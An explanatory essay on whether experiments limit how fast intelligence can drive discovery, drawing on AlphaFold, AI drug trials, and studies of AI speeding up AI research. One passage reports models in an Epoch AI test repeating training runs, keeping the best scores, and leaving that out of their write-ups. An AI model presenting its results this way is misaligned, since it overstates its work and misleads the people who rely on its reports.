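Measuring an acceleration takes at least three frames, since two give only a speed. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped at the first frame falls about 2 centimetres by the third. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for that distance differ by roughly one part in a billion, which is less than the width of an atom, so no webcam could show which theory was right. Yudkowsky's claim is only about thinking of the theory, and it has some merit, because Einstein also had few relevant measurements. The most useful was a tiny unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers needed many decades of careful observation to detect it. Hardly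 any of the millions of bits in a webcam frame are relevant to the question, and Yudkowsky accepts that a bit gives no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In his blog post *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), he calls this "a confusion between intelligence and work". He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading everything published on the subject, because the necessary data don't exist yet and experiments on living things take months or years. He also argues that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

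Kelly (2017) adds that simulations won't remove the delay, because a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. The premise seems right, but what a model leaves out often doesn't matter. For example, astronomers can predict where Mars will be in a century without simulating the rocks on it.

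The collider example is less one-sided than Kelly suggests. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists found it in 2012 with a collider 27 kilometres around. The theorists arrived at the idea by thought, but experiments were needed to measure the particle's mass and establish that it existed.

Kelly and Yudkowsky disagree less than their examples suggest. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery significantly. The humans in Yudkowsky's example read the senders' physics papers and need someone to mix the proteins, so they rely on others for experiments and physical work. Kelly and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about how much can still be discovered from existing data. A scenario that Kelly mocks in his post provides a test. In it, an AI works out within hours how proteins fold and orders some from a laboratory.

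### What AlphaFold learned from old data

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a typical chain could in principle take about 10^300 shapes, so nobody could find the right one by checking them all. Biologists measured shapes in the laboratory, often by growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it, which could take months or years. By 2020 the Protein Data Bank, their shared archive, held about 170,000 structures. Determining them all again would cost about $17 billion, at a commonly quoted $100,000 each.

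That year, DeepMind entered the second version of its program AlphaFold in a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. John Jumper and colleagues reported in 2021 that AlphaFold's median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

AlphaFold got much of its information from evolution. Different species have slightly different versions of the same protein. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded shape, one positively charged and the other negatively. If a mutation reverses the first charge, the two repel each other and the protein may stop working, unless another mutation reverses the second. Amino acids that tend to change together across species are therefore probably neighbours. AlphaFold learned to turn such clues into positions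 by training on the measured structures and about 350,000 of its own predictions.

AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell sharply when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, but having more than 100 helped little. So a lack of data limited its predictions for some proteins, while for others more sequences would have added little.

Yudkowsky can fairly cite AlphaFold, because most of the data it used had been public for years and contained far more information than people had extracted. By 2022 DeepMind had released more than 200 million predicted structures, over 1,000 times as many as laboratories had measured in half a century. Kelly can also cite AlphaFold, because without those measurements the program couldn't have learned to predict structures and nobody could have checked its predictions.

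Laboratory experiments are still necessary despite AlphaFold's predictions. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared the predictions with new X-ray data in 2023 and found that even the most confident ones had about twice the error of measured structures. About a tenth of these predictions had mistakes serious enough to mislead someone designing a drug. AlphaFold also usually predicts one static structure, but proteins move, and some have no fixed shape. In 2021 Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that it confidently predicted the positions of 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, while experiments had covered 17%. Much of the remainder probably has no single correct structure.

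### From protein structures to drugs

Besides fitting a protein, a drug must reach the right tissue, avoid poisoning the patient and change the course of the disease, and hardly any of this follows from the protein's shape.

AI can greatly reduce the number of tests needed early in drug discovery. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues tested 2,335 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli*, and 120 of them (5%) stopped its growth. They trained a neural network on the results and used it to choose 99 compounds from another collection, of which 51 stopped the bacterium's growth. The two collections differed, so the comparison is rough, but the network seems to have cut the tests needed per success about tenfold. One of its choices, halicin, killed bacteria that resist many existing antibiotics.

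Results in patients are more mixed. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted AI-discovered drugs that had completed trials by the end of 2023. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which looks for signs that a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate. Ten drugs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern makes sense if AI has become good at designing molecules but not yet at identifying which proteins are worth targeting, since that depends on biology that nobody has fully measured.

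Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, is one of the most advanced examples of AI drug design. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule, and reported going from target to candidate drug in about 18 months. Tests in people began in 2021. In 2025 the company and its partners published a 12-week trial with 71 patients, in which lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres on the placebo. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

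Cleverer analysis can't remove that uncertainty. If a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 55%, researchers need about 1,600 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of evidence. If recovery takes a year, the trial takes at least a year. Researchers might find a blood test that reveals the benefit after a month, but they would need other trials to show that the test could be trusted.

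### Amodei's list and the embodied bottleneck

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to say how much extra intelligence would achieve in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrowed a question from economics, which is how much one more unit of an input adds when the others stay fixed, and named five things that could hold intelligence back:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells divide
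- missing data, as in particle physics
- complexity and chaos, which make some systems unpredictable
- human constraints, including laws, trial rules and people's habits
- the laws of physics.

Amodei thinks intelligence can loosen several of these over time, for example by inventing experiments that use cells in a dish instead of animals, but he doesn't expect it to loosen the laws of physics. He forecast that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. If thinking took almost no time, a tenfold gain would mean that about a tenth of today's research time is unavoidable waiting. Amodei didn't measure that share, and Kelly would presumably guess a higher one.

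Genewein and colleagues describe a related "embodied bottleneck". An AI might think of new physical laws at digital speed, but someone would have to check them against the world before they were useful. Chemical reactions take time, heavy objects are slow to move, and nobody can simulate a new organism precisely enough to skip the experiment. They write that if AI needs new basic concepts to keep improving, its intelligence might grow only as fast as empirical science. However, the record in mathematics suggests that AI can go a long way by combining existing concepts.

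AI can sometimes find the right explanation without doing experiments, as a case from microbiology shows. In 2025 Google gave its AI co-scientist a question that José Penadés's team in London had spent years on, about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, its top suggestion was the explanation the team had confirmed but not yet published. Penadés said that having the idea at the start would have saved years. But some of the groundwork had already been published, and it was the team's experiments that showed which suggestion was right.

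### When the experiments are computer runs

Kelly's objection applies to AI research too, because a researcher with an idea for training models better usually has to train some models to see whether it works, and that takes time on expensive chips. Still, AI research seems to be the field where the objection could be easiest to escape, because the experiments are computations and nobody has to wait for a cell to divide.

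*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could do AI research alone. The researchers chose a recent human invention, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the method, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent something comparable. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method didn't help.

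A shortage of experiments doesn't seem to explain these results. Both models spent some of their chip time repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If scores vary randomly, the best of ten identical runs beats the typical run by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, so a useless method can look like an improvement. The models' reasoning mentioned this problem, but their write-ups barely did or left it out. Better judgement would have got more from the same chips. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in training, but that wasn't enough for either to match it. GPT-6 Astra got the top score by partly rebuilding the method, and Fable 5.1 abandoned it after several failed experiments.

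The test covered only one method, which is a small sample. It was also demanding, because Epoch AI compared each model's single project with a human project that had succeeded well enough to publish, and many human projects don't.

The evidence from inside a company is quite different. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, produced the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The two findings are compatible, because a model that can't run a project alone may still save people a great deal of work.

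METR's estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

If the estimate is roughly right, it gives a rare measurement of how much experiments slow thought down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to supply half the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Algorithms in turn depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments.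 If those two matter equally, then

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research work × experiment computing)

and tripling the pace without extra computing for experiments takes nine times the research work. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas go first. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

So a tenfold gain in researchers' speed may have only doubled progress. Other measures of output overstate gains in the same way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the code each engineer contributes, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

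Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR overestimates AI's share of the acceleration. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so a company has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments at the same time. Counting that extra computing power brings AI's share below half. If so, experiments limit AI progress even more than METR's figure implies, and restricting the computing power available for research would slow progress more.

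Unlike Amdahl's law, Cotra's square-root formula sets no upper limit on the gain from faster thought. Under the formula, researchers who think 1,000 times faster would improve algorithms about 32 times as fast. This assumes that more thought can always make up for fewer experiments, for example by choosing them better. That is plausible over a modest range but can't hold indefinitely, as the example of the chemist with ten tests shows. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but nobody has data on what happens when thought is 1,000 times faster.

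### Height or pace?

Chaos prevents even the cleverest forecaster from predicting next year's weather, but a chemist will know her answer once she has run the tests. In protein science, medicine and AI research, the need for experiments therefore mostly limits how fast knowledge grows, not how much a mind can eventually have. The exceptions are questions whose evidence no longer exists. For example, if no trace of the first living cell's genes survives, no future experiment will recover their exact sequence.

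The need for experiments puts a ceiling on efficiency, as it did in the example of the taxi driver and the bridge that closed on Fridays. A chemist who knows how to mix her compounds already needs as few tests as any machine would, but a machine that runs a million such searches at once can still discover far more than she can.

Progress can be fast even when experiments limit its pace. Suppose each round of improvement doubles an AI system's abilities on some scale. If a round takes five years of laboratory work, abilities grow fourfold in a decade. If it takes two months of computer runs, they grow 64-fold in a year. AI research is much closer to the second case, and its experiments can get faster, because a more efficient training method lets researchers test more ideas on the same chips.

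AI research may also get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They point out that a company could start 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours or weeks, but those researchers would still need chips for their experiments. New chips come from factories that take years to build, so software can improve quickly for a while before hardware limits it.
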